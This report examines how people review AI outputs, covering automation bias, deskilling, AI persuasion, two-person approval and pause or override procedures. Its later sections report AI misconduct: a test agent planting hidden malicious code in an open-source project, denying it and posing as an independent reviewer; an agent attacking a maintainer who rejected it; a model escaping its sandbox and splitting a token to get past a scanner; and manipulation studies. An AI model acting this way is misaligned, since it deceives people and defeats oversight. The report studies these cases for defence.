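Uncertainty ratings have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on the average rating from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

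The researchers didn't test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately, so either could be responsible. They also inserted the errors themselves, and these may have been easier for the three other models to detect than a model's natural mistakes. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* also warns of correlated errors when one AI system evaluates another. If all the models misread a smudged invoice in the same way, a green light will make the clerk less likely to look at it.

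A second model would be more useful to the warehouse manager if it had to name a specific fault, such as "Dan has eight hours' rest before Monday's shift", because she could then check the objection herself.

#### Raw evidence and the effort of saying no

*AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which people became better at checking and steering an AI system's data analysis when it broke the work into steps and assumptions that they could edit. The result gives some support to showing reviewers the material behind an answer, but it doesn't show how many more errors they would catch. Showing everything is unlikely to work, since a manager with five minutes can't read 40 pages of time records. Each claim should appear beside the record that could disprove it.

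Firms can also make it easier to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. On many approval screens, approving takes one click, while rejecting opens a form with compulsory fields. Firms could let people reject with one click and collect their reasons later.

### When a person and an AI do worse together

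Adding a reviewer doesn't guarantee a better result than leaving the work to the person or the AI, whichever is better. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

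Later trials with stronger models fit this pattern. In Everett and colleagues' trial, neither group of clinicians scored above the AI alone, although the differences were not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial. *AI Consilium* describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 did very well on its own.

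The rule for when a check pays shows how this happens. If checking is free, every mistake counts equally, and the reviewer replaces each wrong answer she catches with the right one, her review improves on the AI alone only when the error rate p, catch rate d and false rejection rate f satisfy:

p·d > (1 − p)·f

At the rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 20.2% and 7.3%, reviewers repair more answers than they spoil only if the AI is wrong more than about 27% of the time. With reward and feedback, that threshold falls to about 16%. Reviewers therefore have to become more selective as AI systems become more accurate, or they will make the answers worse overall.

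In most organisations, some mistakes matter more than others, so a review can be worthwhile even when it lowers overall accuracy. A reviewer can also have information that the system lacks, such as a delivery that a customer arranged by phone. Her review is most useful when she uses that information, and least useful when she repeats a calculation that the software does better.

### Rejecting sound advice after a mistake

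Some people trust a system too little, particularly after they have seen it fail. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* warns that doctors may react the same way to software that mislabels a growth or raises too many alerts.

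Rejecting sound instructions can be expensive. Suppose the invented firm has just lost money to a forged invoice, and its reviewers, who check all 2,000 instructions a week, become warier. Their false rejection rate rises from 5% to 15%, so they reject another 196 sound instructions a week, which costs £7,840 at £40 each. If their catch rate also rises from 60% to 80%, they stop eight more wrong instructions a week. The extra caution saves money only if a wrong instruction costs more than £980 on average.

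Seeing mistakes doesn't always have this effect. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with reward and feedback, participants learned at once when they had followed a wrong answer, yet they rejected fewer of the chatbot's right answers than the other group did. Some may have stopped consulting it, which these figures would not measure. But prompt, specific feedback may also have taught participants when to doubt the chatbot, rather than to doubt it in general, as people do after a single memorable failure.

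After a failure, a manager should tell reviewers what went wrong and how often it happens. If the scheduler used an old copy of the leave calendar, reviewers should check leave on every roster until somebody fixes the fault, but the fault gives them no reason to reject its calculations of working hours.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer can spot errors only while she still knows how to do the work. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after.

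The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures before their centres introduced the software and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the doctors may not have lost any skill. The study didn't assign procedures at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the season or another change at the centres may also have contributed.

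Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with the software. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
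| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after losing the software differed significantly from its rate before getting it. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software, but showed no clear sign of having learned anything lasting from it.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The statistical uncertainty is consistent with a fall among the experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Also, the Norwegian doctors no longer had the software by the final phase, while the Polish centres used it routinely. A doctor who is used to having it may look less carefully when she works without it, which would be a lapse of attention rather than a lasting loss of skill.

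According to The Straits Times, airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills. The warehouse manager could likewise draw up one roster in ten herself. If each took two hours, she would spend about ten hours a year on this. Nobody has shown that it would keep her good at finding faults in the software's rosters, but it would at least remind her what she has to consider.

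### Checking the roster

To check the roster properly, the manager begins before she opens it. She spends two minutes with the delivery diary and notes, on paper, which shifts she expects to be difficult. Monday morning is one, because somebody may have worked late on Sunday. Saturday morning is another, because two lorries are due and not the usual one. Then she compares each claim in the summary with a record that the scheduling software did not produce:

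| The summary | What she opens | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody works more than 40 hours | Last week's time-clock records | Dan finishes at 22:00 on Sunday and starts at 06:00 on Monday. The firm requires 11 hours' rest |
| Every shift has two people | The training file | One of the two on Thursday night is a trainee, who doesn't count towards the minimum |
| Every shift has a licensed driver | The licence register | The only driver on Wednesday afternoon has a licence that expires on Tuesday |
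| The wage bill is 3% under budget | The delivery diary | Saturday morning needs four people to unload two lorries, and the roster has two |

The software had added up the hours correctly, but only within the week. It had also counted the trainee as a full worker, used an out-of-date copy of the licence data, and staffed Saturday as if it were an average one. Part of the saving that the summary presents as an achievement comes from leaving Saturday two people short.

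The whole check takes her about 15 minutes, which costs £15 at the rate used for the earlier examples. If one roster in 50 has a serious fault and she catches 80% of these faults, the check is worth its cost when such a fault costs more than about £940, ignoring the cost of needless objections. She could reduce the cost by having ordinary software compare rest periods, trainees and licences with the original records every week. She would then only have to check Saturday's lorries, where her own knowledge matters most.

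She has to open the licence register itself, because the scheduling software's licence page shows the same outdated copy that caused the mistake.

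## Resisting persuasion and pressure from an AI system

When a warehouse manager rejects a roster, ordinary scheduling software doesn't try to change her mind. An agent built on a language model can argue with her by answering each objection, repeating its request in different words, or producing somebody who appears to agree with it. In July 2026, an AI agent did all of these things to strangers online during a British government test.

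### The agent and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and that most were part of one agent's sustained effort.

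That agent wrongly concluded that a real open-source project was connected to the exercise. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. The agent proposed a change that combined a working bug fix with hidden harmful code, and spent 34 hours trying to get it accepted, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

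An outsider spotted the code, although AISI's summary credits a maintainer with catching it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on Reuters, identifies the outsider as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas with no connection to AISI. He warned on the project's public page that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, altered the code to look harmless and kept urging the maintainer to accept it. It also claimed that the harmful part had been left in by accident after private testing.

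The agent then used a second account to join the discussion, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It used the first account to thank the second for "the independent verification". According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would not look coordinated. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that the agent also emailed developers under invented names and signed one bug report in Danish to win over a Danish-speaking maintainer.

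Demir didn't know that he was arguing with an AI system, and he began to doubt himself when two accounts contradicted him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with Claude's help, and found that he had been right. The maintainer confirmed that the code was malicious and closed the request.

### Why the refusal worked, and how far the case reaches

The maintainer could judge the code itself. It contained malware no matter how many accounts praised it, so he did not have to work out whether the request came from a developer, a criminal or a machine. He also had the authority to refuse without asking anyone. Demir lacked that authority and could only warn, which would have achieved little if the maintainer had ignored him.

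A default setting on GitHub, which hosts the project, may also have helped. According to the security group Red Sky Alliance, GitHub holds the automatic checks on a newcomer's first change until a maintainer approves them, which gave the reviewer a chance to catch the code. The hold applies to every newcomer, so it works even when nobody is suspicious.

But this is a single case, and the outcome depended partly on luck. AISI says that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have found the malware if a student had not happened to look. A maintainer who gave way to a similar campaign might never find out, so the known cases probably overstate how often people resist.

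The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and had deliberately given the agents internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the intended limits. AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone, but did not forbid it either. It cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Later simulations suggest that the problem isn't confined to one model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked people, even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other developers. These simulations don't show how many people would give way, because they examine only the models' behaviour.

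The maintainer was in an easier position than the clerk with the £18,400 payment request. Delay did him little harm, no employer had set him a target, and he already had the evidence he needed. The clerk has to get hers from other people while the agent, or whoever has manipulated it, presses her to hurry.

### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an AI system can change people's opinions. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. An AI system or a person then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, and they rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI system or a person. The most persuasive humans could win prizes of up to £1,000.

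| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

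In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who discussed the charity with the AI gave 21.3p more on average than people who had chatted about something else, and those who discussed it with a professional fundraiser gave 6.6p more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people were persuaded, whether or not the claims were true. The share of false claims participants received had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

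Most of the AI's effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. But a finance clerk who is persuaded for only ten minutes can still approve a payment that the firm never recovers.

In other respects the experiments probably exaggerate the danger to staff. Participants couldn't look up a correct answer to a policy question, whereas a clerk can compare a payment with a signed order. Participants also risked at most £1 and had no procedure to follow. But the results do give a company reason to limit what its own AI agents may write. A request with 50 words of explanation and links to the records would expose the clerk to fewer unsupported claims than a page of argument. An outsider's AI system won't be bound by that limit, but the company can refuse to consider any request that doesn't arrive on its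 standard form. The researchers limited length and speed together, so it's unclear how much a word limit alone would achieve.

### When the aim is hidden

Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion towards a position that the AI argued for openly. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advice from an AI system with a hidden goal of getting the person to choose badly. Their 233 participants considered imaginary situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

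One of the three AI agents tried to help participants. The second had a hidden instruction to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional situations, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful agent, 42.3% with the agent that had only the hidden instruction, and 41.5% with the one that also had the tactics. In the financial situations, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. The figure for the helpful agent is 28.3% in the paper's results section but 35.8% in its abstract, so the hidden instruction added roughly 25 to 35 percentage points, depending on which is used.

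Giving the agent a list of tactics therefore added almost nothing to its influence. Training staff to recognise named tricks may not help much if an AI system can mislead them by recommending the wrong thing in a helpful tone. Few participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. In the financial situations, 13.2% of those with the first manipulative agent did so, compared with 28.9% of those whose agent had the list. The researchers did not ask about this directly, so more may have had suspicions. The second group mentioned such signs about twice as often but chose badly at about the same rate.

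The products were invented and unbranded, so participants could not look them up, and they lost nothing by choosing badly. An employee who checks the supplier's contract is better placed to resist persuasion. The experiment better reflects cases where an employee decides from the conversation alone.

### Rules that work without suspicion

If people often fail to notice manipulation, procedures should protect them even when they suspect nothing. The following rules therefore apply to every request of a given kind, whether or not anyone feels pressured.

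| Pressure | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | The kind of action determines the waiting time, whatever deadline the message gives | Some genuine emergencies wait |
| Claimed authority | Only a person on the firm's own list can grant an exception, and must enter it personally | Exceptions stall when that person is away |
| Apparent agreement of others | Only recorded approvals from assigned people count | Useful outside opinions carry no formal weight |
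| Repeated requests | A refusal stands until a relevant record changes | A mistaken refusal takes longer to correct |
| Flattery | Whoever talks with the AI system does not approve its requests | The approver knows less of the background |

None of the experiments tested these rules. They are inferences from how the pressure works, and a firm would have to find out whether its staff follow them.

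The rules on urgency and authority take a decision away from the person under pressure. If every payment to a new supplier must wait until the next morning, the clerk has no authority to pay the same day, even if the agent insists. If the agent reports that the finance director has waived the wait, she can reply that the director must enter the waiver himself. If someone may have taken over his account, she still needs to confirm the waiver with him through a second channel.

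In the AISI case, the apparent agreement came from an account that the agent had created for the purpose. A rule that counts only assigned reviewers' approvals would have excluded that endorsement, however well the agent timed it. Anyone could still have pointed out a fault in the code, as Demir did. Outsiders' objections can be worth investigating even under such a rule, because a needless investigation usually does much less harm than accepting malware.

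Repetition is effective because the requester needs to succeed only once. Suppose the clerk has a 10% chance of giving way each time the agent asks. After ten independent requests, the chance that she has given way at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A rule that reopens a refused payment only when a relevant record changes, such as when a new order is signed, keeps the figure near 10%. The software should attach the refusal to the payee and the account rather than to the sender. The agent in the AISI case considered returning under a new identity, and a refusal tied to its old one would not have applied. It also replaced its harmful code twice after being caught, so a revised request needs a complete check, not just a check of the changes.

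Flattery is hard to forbid because it often resembles good service. Sabour and colleagues found that the agent that had the list tried to make participants feel good in 30% of its replies in the financial situations and 46% in the emotional ones, but used urgency in only 3% and 0.3%. A clerk who has learned to watch for threats and deadlines would miss most of what this agent did. The agent's charm is less likely to affect the decision if a colleague who has not taken part in the conversation approves the payment based on the order and the contract.

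A written rule also gives people a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on their personal judgement. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, closed a proposed code change from an account that identified itself as an AI agent, because the project requires people who understand the code to take part in its review. The account responded with an article accusing him of insecurity and of protecting his turf, according to *AI Agent Publishes Hit Piece on matplotlib Maintainer After PR Rejection* (2026), a post on a website about AI tools. It is unclear how much a person directed the account. The policy let Shambaugh refuse the change without having to argue about the quality of the code, but the account still attacked him.

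Rules also shift the pressure to whoever can grant exceptions. If one finance director can shorten a required waiting period, an attacker who knows this will put pressure on him. For the largest or least reversible actions, a firm may therefore not want any one person to be able to grant an exception.

### Two-person approval

Suppose a campaign of pressure works on one person in five. If an action needs two people's consent and they decide independently, the chance that the campaign works on both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

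Two people who read the same thread may not decide independently. If messages persuade one reader in five on average, each message may persuade a fifth of its readers, or one message in five may persuade nearly everyone. In the second case, a message that persuades the first person will probably persuade the second too, so the chance that both give way is close to 20%.

In general, if each approver gives way with probability p, and r is the correlation between their decisions (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always decide alike), then:

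chance that both give way = p² + r·p·(1 − p)

| Arrangement (each person gives way 20% of the time) | Chance that the harmful action goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One approver | 20% |
| Two independent approvers | 4% |
| Two whose decisions are moderately linked (r = 0.5) | 12% |
| Two who nearly always decide alike (r = 0.9) | 18.4% |
| Any two of ten independent people, whom the requester may approach in turn | 62% |

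Requiring two approvals is worse than having a single approver if the AI system can keep asking until any two of ten people agree, because it needs only the two most willing. The software should assign the second approver, and a refusal by either person should stop the request from going to anyone else.

The firm can keep the two decisions separate by giving the second approver the request and the original records but not the discussion. She should record her decision before she learns what the first approver decided. The order mattered for Demir, who reached the right conclusion alone and began to doubt it only after reading the replies. The approvers should also not report to the same impatient manager, since a private message from him could influence both even if neither saw the thread.

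Both approvers also need to be real, separate people. The two accounts in the AISI discussion looked like an author and a reviewer, but one agent ran both. An organisation can create the same problem by accident if it lets AI agents approve each other's work. This happened in the Journal's shop when Seymour Cash accepted the forged board decision that Claudius passed on.

#### What a second approver costs

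A second approval takes time and gives the firm another chance to reject a sound payment. If two approvers each independently reject 5% of sound payments, and either can block a payment, the combined false rejection rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Checking takes a few minutes, but the payment may wait half a day for the second approver to return from a meeting.

In the invented firm, 60 instructions a week involve a new payee or a changed account. Suppose that 54 are sound. At £6 per check, a second approver costs up to £360 a week, and wrongly rejecting more of the sound instructions adds about £103, for a total of roughly £24,000 a year. If the approvers decide independently, adding the second reduces the chance of giving in to pressure by 16 percentage points, so the arrangement saves money if people use pressure to seek more than about £150,000 a year in harmful payments. If the approvers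 nearly always decide alike, the reduction is only 1.6 points and the threshold rises to £1.5 million. These figures ignore the ordinary mistakes that a second approver may catch.

People may also co-sign out of habit. If the first approver gives way 20% of the time, and the second signs without reading 90% of the time and gives way in 20% of the remaining cases, the chance that a harmful payment passes is 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or 18.4%. The first approver may then relax because someone else will look. If that raises her chance of giving way to 30%, the figure becomes 27.6%, and the firm would be safer with one careful approver, at 20%. Requiring the second approver to copy the account number from the signed contract, instead of pressing a button, makes it harder to sign without looking.

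Separate approvers can still make the same mistake if both rely on the same AI summary. Suppose the purchasing agent's summary reads "new supplier, verified, matches order", but no one has verified the supplier. Each approver decides alone and without seeing the agent's arguments, yet both approve because they trust the summary, and being able to resist pressure does not help them detect the error.

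The firm could have one approver confirm the order with the colleague who placed it and the other confirm the account number with the supplier. This saves time and covers more kinds of fraud. However, if only the account number is false, the first approver will find a genuine order and approve the payment. The firm then depends entirely on the second approver, and the chance that pressure succeeds is back to 20%. For its largest payments, the firm needs both approvers to check both facts.

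## Pausing, overriding and escalating an instruction

An approver who rings the supplier and hears a different account number has found a fault, but the payment may still go out within the hour. She has to stop it before she knows whether the fault is a typing mistake or fraud.

A pause is usually the cheapest response to a doubt. In the invented firm, holding an instruction for an hour costs 50p on average and rejecting a sound one costs £40, so eighty needless one-hour holds cost as much as one needless rejection. The firm can therefore let anybody pause an instruction on a vague suspicion, but ask for better grounds for an override.

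### The steps of a pause

For the clerk with the £18,400 request, a complete procedure might run as follows:

1. She presses "hold" without asking anyone. Everyone who handles an instruction can do this, and so can the people it affects, such as an employee on a draft roster. A few words are enough as a reason.
2. The hold covers the payee and the account, so the software can't pass the payment to a colleague or issue it again under a new reference. Payments to other suppliers continue.
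3. The software alerts the colleague who placed the order, the finance manager, the team that runs the purchasing agent, and the other clerks, who may have similar requests in their lists. Nobody tells the supplier the reason for the delay, because the supplier may be the fraudster.
4. The hold lasts until noon the next day, which leaves time for a second-channel check.
5. If the finance manager doesn't answer within an hour, the software contacts her deputy. If neither has answered by noon the next day, the payment stays on hold and the dispute goes to the finance director.
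6. The person who decides the dispute releases, corrects or cancels the payment, and records the evidence that settled the doubt. The clerk can lift her own hold on a small payment but not on this one, because anyone who wanted the money would keep pressing her to do so. The agent can never lift a hold.

The hardest of these decisions is how much to stop. Holding one payment is enough if only one invoice is bad. If the agent has been copying account numbers from forged emails, other payments probably have the same fault, so the firm should hold every payment to a changed account. If the agent has acted outside its permissions, the firm has to suspend it and withdraw its access, since holding its payments won't prevent it from sending emails or editing records.

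Suspending the whole agent costs little if the stop is short. The agent issues 2,000 instructions in a 40-hour week, or 50 an hour. During a one-hour stop, those 50 wait half an hour on average, which costs £12.50 in total. An eight-hour stop delays 400 instructions by an average of four hours and costs £800. The cost rises with the square of the stop's length, because both the number of waiting instructions and the average wait increase. It therefore makes sense to let a junior employee stop the agent for up to an hour and to require a manager's consent for anything longer. These figures assume that the backlog clears as soon as the agent restarts and that none of the delayed instructions has a fixed deadline.

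Some work has to continue while the system that directs it is paused. If software directs a hospital's porters, suspending it leaves patients waiting in corridors unless the staff have another way to assign jobs. The organisation has to prepare that alternative in advance, even if it is only a paper list and someone who still knows how to use it.

### When nobody answers

Suppose the finance manager and her deputy each have a 70% chance of answering in time. If their absences are independent, neither will answer in 9% of cases, or about 12 of the 130 instructions that the reviewers stop each week. Adding a third contact with the same chance of answering would reduce this to three or four a week. Real absences tend to coincide at weekends and on holidays, so the true figures would be higher.

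In those cases, the outcome depends on the default. Under "no answer means stop", the instruction stays on hold. Under "no answer means proceed", it takes effect when the time runs out. Let q be the chance that the instruction is wrong, L the loss if a wrong one takes effect, and D the cost of stopping a sound one. Stopping is the cheaper default when:

q·L > (1 − q)·D

Of the 130 instructions that the reviewers stop, 32 are wrong, so q is about 25%. If D is £40, the firm should keep a challenged instruction on hold when a mistake would cost more than about £123. For an unchallenged instruction, q is only 2% and the threshold is £1,960. The firm can sensibly let unchallenged instructions take effect after a delay and keep challenged ones on hold, because challenged instructions are much more likely to be wrong.

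The answer also depends on what stopping would do:

| Challenged instruction | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a new supplier | Stop | The money is hard to recover, and most suppliers can wait a day |
| Delete old records | Stop | Nobody can undo the deletion, and keeping the records costs little |
| Work tomorrow's new roster | Use last week's roster | Without any roster, nobody knows when to come in |
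| Leave the building after a smoke alarm | Proceed | A needless evacuation does far less harm than a fire |

People can abuse either default. If silence counts as consent, a fraudster can send a request on the evening before a public holiday. If silence counts as refusal, someone with a grudge can obstruct the firm by objecting to everything. The firm can protect itself by counting only working hours towards a deadline and requiring new evidence before anyone puts the same instruction on hold again.

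### Toyota's cord and stop-work authority

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord beside her station. A light and a tune alert the team leader while the line keeps moving. If he can deal with the fault before the car reaches the end of the station, he cancels the signal and the line keeps running. Otherwise, that part of the line stops automatically. This lets a worker ask for help without immediately causing an expensive stoppage, and it keeps the fault from moving down the line if the team leader doesn't respond.

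The cord's effect on quality is difficult to isolate. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a GM factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called NUMMI. It rehired many of the previous workers and let them stop the line. Womack, Jones and Roos reported in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) that NUMMI had 45 assembly defects per 100 cars, compared with 135 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. But NUMMI also had new training, teamwork and production methods, so the difference can't be attributed to the cord alone.

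In hazardous industries, the equivalent is stop-work authority. A 2013 US rule requires offshore oil and gas operators to let everyone on a facility stop work or decline a task, without fear of reprisal, if they see an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so at once. Only the person with ultimate authority on the facility may restart the work, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

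A right to stop work is useful only if somebody recognises the danger. In April 2010, company policy on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig allowed anyone to stop work. A pressure test gave abnormal readings, but the people in charge accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out that evening, and the explosion killed 11 people. A better rule might have required them to stop whenever a reading was abnormal and nobody had confirmed the cause, even if they all felt safe.

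### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

At Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, staff could see that something was wrong but had no rule for stopping it. On 1 August 2012 the firm's order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends them to stock exchanges, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The router was conventional software, not AI, but the case is unusually well documented in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American financial markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

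A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody had checked his work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disconnected the counter that signalled when an order was complete, so the function kept sending orders. The router made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight missed several chances to limit the loss. Between about 8:01 and 9:30, when the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, gave no automatic warning and couldn't halt the router.

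The technology team then looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse.

The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of delay. The router ran for 45 minutes, probably without the team ever deciding to let it run that long. At each point, a few more minutes of diagnosis may have seemed reasonable, especially if disconnecting a major broker looked more drastic. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC press release, 2013).

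A firm with an AI purchasing agent could tell its staff to suspend the agent, and then investigate, if it issues more than 150 instructions in an hour (three times its normal rate) or if nobody can explain an anomaly within five minutes. Software can apply the hourly limit automatically. The firm would still need to check individual instructions, because a limit on volume wouldn't catch one large fraudulent payment.

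### OpenAI's pause in 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods and explains why the company suspended internal use of it. OpenAI had more time to react when the model misbehaved because only a limited group of its own staff had access.

In one incident, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the competition's instructions were to submit them as a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then published its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

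In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

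OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged actions one at a time, and each action could look acceptable alone. Before restoring access, the company built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

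OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. On that basis, it restored limited access under continued monitoring.

Building the restart test from the incidents is a good idea for any organisation, but OpenAI's test is hard to judge from outside. The company gives no catch rate and acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so a session without incident may mean that the safeguards worked or that the model never tried anything. OpenAI also rated the severity of the misses itself. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on the machine if it hadn't timed out, and a colleague with long-running work there might have rated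 it differently.

When the monitor raises an alarm, the user decides whether to continue, but the user is also waiting for the result. This arrangement is convenient when most alarms are false, and OpenAI says it has been tuning the system to reduce needless interruptions. But a user who has dismissed 20 false alarms may dismiss the next one without reading it. For the most serious alarms, an organisation could require approval from someone who has no stake in finishing the task.

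A pause also can't undo what has already happened. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other competitors had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, several of which later held the record.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

Overriding an instruction, unlike pausing it, replaces one decision with another, which may be worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still choose whom to hire. After the test was introduced, new hires stayed about 15% longer. However, managers who more often chose yellow applicants over available green ones hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between applicant pools.

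If those managers had mainly been using information the test didn't capture, their exceptions should have led to better hires. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. Their main measure was how long people stayed, which matters a great deal to a call centre but doesn't cover everything a manager might value.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score and decide whether the county should investigate. A technical fault made the software miscalculate some of these scores. Nobody had told the staff which scores were wrong, yet they were less likely to follow the miscalculated ones, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.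 The study doesn't show that staff caught every error or that children were safer as a result.

The two groups probably had different information. The call screeners had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the facts. The hiring managers had mostly their impressions of the applicants. The faulty scores also came from mistakes in the inputs, which are easier to spot than a bad prediction from correct data.

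Some people are much better at overriding algorithms than others. In a 2023 working paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. The judges who did better seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

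Newer experiments don't settle whether it is better to override an AI or defer to it. In the 2026 study of tissue samples, the experts would have done better to keep their first judgement than to switch to the AI's. In Everett and colleagues' trial the same year, the AI did so well alone that overriding it could have improved the results only slightly.

The share of rejections that are justified depends as much on the system's error rate as on the reviewer's skill. If reviewers were as selective as the participants in Shaw and Nave's study who received rewards and feedback, about 84% of their rejections would be justified when half the system's answers are wrong, but only about 10% when 2% are wrong.

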